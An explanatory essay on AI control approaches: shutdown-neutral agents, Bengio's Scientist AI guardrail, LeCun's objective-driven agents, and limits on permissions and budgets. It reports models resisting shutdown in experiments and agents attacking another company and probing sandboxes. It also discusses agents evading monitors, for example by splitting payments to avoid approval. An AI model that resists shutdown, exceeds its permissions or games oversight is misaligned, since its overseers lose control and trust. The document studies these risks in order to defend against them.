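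Thornley proposes removing both preferences. His agents have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent may prefer two coins to one in a five-step game, but it has no preference between any five-step game and any two-step game. It should therefore have no reason of its own to keep itself running longer.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in simple grid games. Moving onto a certain square made the game longer, and the agents earned reward by collecting coins. The researchers measured two things. "Usefulness" was the average share of coins an agent collected, out of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. "Neutrality" was highest when an agent was equally likely to choose each length:

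Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l, and Σ means adding up the results for every length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the same length 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

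Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still achieve much less than an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or two coins if it extends the game to five steps. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game contained 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5, yet both would still have perfect usefulness scores. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

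This drawback arises only when an agent can affect how long it runs. An owner who wants five steps can often schedule five, and then a neutral agent will work as hard as any other. But many ordinary actions affect running time. If charging a battery counts as prolonging its life, a neutral cleaning robot might choose at random whether to charge. Designers would have to decide which actions count, a problem that doesn't arise for agents in a small grid.

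Thorstad also doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile, because a clear request to allow shutdown may be enough. He describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%.

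In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and none of them resisted. The models also did not resist when they learned that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system.

These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the maths problems, which is reassuring about routine shutdowns. They are less reassuring about an agent with a lot to lose, since the July attackers broke rules they understood. If Thornley's method worked in real systems, it would remove the reason to break the rule, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying up suppliers or deceiving customers while it was running.

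### Predictors with no goals of their own

In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have broad general knowledge but no goals and no means of acting on the world. Bengio compared it to the laws of physics in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), since they can be used to predict what will happen but don't favour any outcome.

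Bengio explained the method in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Scientist AI would learn from roughly the same text as today's language models, but its developers would label nearly all of it as things people have said, and a much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. If the text contains the sentence "the Earth is flat", the system has to explain why somebody wrote it, which includes estimating the probability that the Earth is flat. It might conclude that the writer belonged to a group with false beliefs. A user could then ask the system what is true, whereas an ordinary language model can only predict what a person would say.

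The first use would be as a guardrail. Before another company's agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm and block it if the chance was too high. This monitor could be more independent than a second copy of the agent, which might have the same hidden goals. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers were. If the limit was a 1% chance of harm, and its best estimate was 0.5% but the true figure could be as high as 8%, it would block the action. The interviewer estimated that building a predictor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed, and Bengio agreed.

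However, people can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it the right questions. A company's owners could ask it how likely each of 10,000 plans is to maximise growth, then carry out the one it rates most likely. The predictor has no ambition, but together with the owners it behaves much like the company agent that buys the region's only supplier.

Bengio accepts this and intends to build agents in much the same way. For each action, the system would estimate the chances of achieving the user's goal and of causing harm. He worries about agents that are much cleverer than their guardrails. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 5,000 different harmful plans has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. He would train a single neural network to be both agent and guardrail, and keep it from favouring actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably.

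He claims a mathematical guarantee that such a system would have a vanishingly small chance of pursuing a difficult, harmful goal of its own accord. The guarantee applies only if the training meets certain conditions, and he expects that early versions probably won't meet them. It also doesn't cover people who use the system to do harm or remove its guardrails. There was no working prototype when he gave the interview, so nobody could say how much less useful the method would make a system. The full agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing models, which is more than his non-profit, LawZero, can afford.

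In 2019, Eric Drexler suggested a different way to do without a general agent. He proposed many separate AI services, each with a limited job. One might forecast a shop's sales while another drafts its contracts, and people would decide how to use the results. No single service would have a reason to seek power over the whole business. The main objection, based on Gwern's argument about tools and agents, is that a firm that lets software connect the services will work faster than one that waits for its staff. That software could then become the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

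### LeCun's case for giving AI goals

After Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, LeCun wrote a reply, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. By LeCun's account, Bengio had said that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give it dangerous drives. LeCun answered that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He thinks language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and simply imitate the people who wrote their training text. He would instead build systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", and include safety guardrails among those goals.

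LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, had already presented this approach as a route to machines that can plan and yet remain "steerable and safe". He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. The company's systems would be agents in the fullest sense, since Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that they are being built to predict the consequences of what they do and choose the best actions.

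LeCun's claim is too strong for systems that only answer questions. A weather forecast is useful even though the program that produces it has no preference about the weather. The claim is more convincing for systems that act, because an agent has to prefer some results to others, as Bengio's planned agents would.

The two men also agree that imitating people makes language models unsafe, but they describe the danger differently. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that current models do have goals, although nobody wrote them down. The models absorb some from human writing and others from trial-and-error training. His account explains the incidents of 2026 better than a lack of objectives does, since the Hugging Face attackers pursued their targets for days.

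The remaining disagreement is mostly about how an agent should recognise harm. LeCun's guardrails, like the coffee robot's penalties, would have to cover every kind of harm in advance. Bengio hopes to avoid writing a complete list. His system would interpret "harm" in ordinary language and refuse to act when unsure what the word covered. That would be an advantage if its judgement were good, but neither approach has yet produced a system that could settle the disagreement.

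### Permissions, budgets and approval

Limits on an agent's means can work even when nobody knows its goals. In 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents later attacked, argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They held that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and are greatest when an agent can write and run its own code without limits.

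Suppose the owners of the company agent let it read sales figures and order stock from five named suppliers, for up to $2,000 a day. It can't open new accounts, hire anyone or change its own permissions. It might still want to buy the region's only supplier, but it could only suggest it. A serious mistake would usually cost a few thousand dollars. The owners would also miss some good opportunities, such as a bankrupt competitor selling its stock cheaply on a Sunday night.

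A rule could require a person to approve certain actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking all of them takes more than eight hours. Checking only the ten that would be hardest to undo takes five minutes. But someone has to pick the right ten, and a clever agent could avoid a check on a $10,000 payment by splitting it into a hundred payments of $100.

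A limit on each agent may not limit what a group of them can do. If 700 agents can each spend $100, together they can spend $70,000. The July attackers could likewise do more together than alone because they pooled their discoveries.

LeCun thinks better barriers would have prevented the attack. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", but that their sandboxes (the sealed-off computers where developers test software) were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right about the sandboxes, but nobody asked the agents to attack another company. An agent that is eager enough will also look for leaks in a better sandbox, so limits on means work best when the agent has little reason to test them.

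### Whether competitors would keep to the limits

A business has its own reasons to adopt some of these limits. It would limit an agent's spending for the same reason it limits spending on an employee's company card. It has less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost its developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A monitor that prevented the disaster would cost $100 million a year. The developer's expected loss is $50 million a year, so it doesn't buy the monitor. If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be $250 million a year, and buying the monitor would save it money.

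In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that most companies would adopt a safe method if it reduced capability only slightly, and that governments could more easily require such a method once it existed. He also wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

Agents that are easily satisfied could spread without much help from governments, if the approach works. Fully neutral agents and close human supervision are harder to sell because competitors that use neither could finish more work. Outsiders would also need to be able to check compliance with any agreement. A bank can confirm that an agent's account has a daily limit, but no inspector can yet examine a model and confirm that 3 units would satisfy it.
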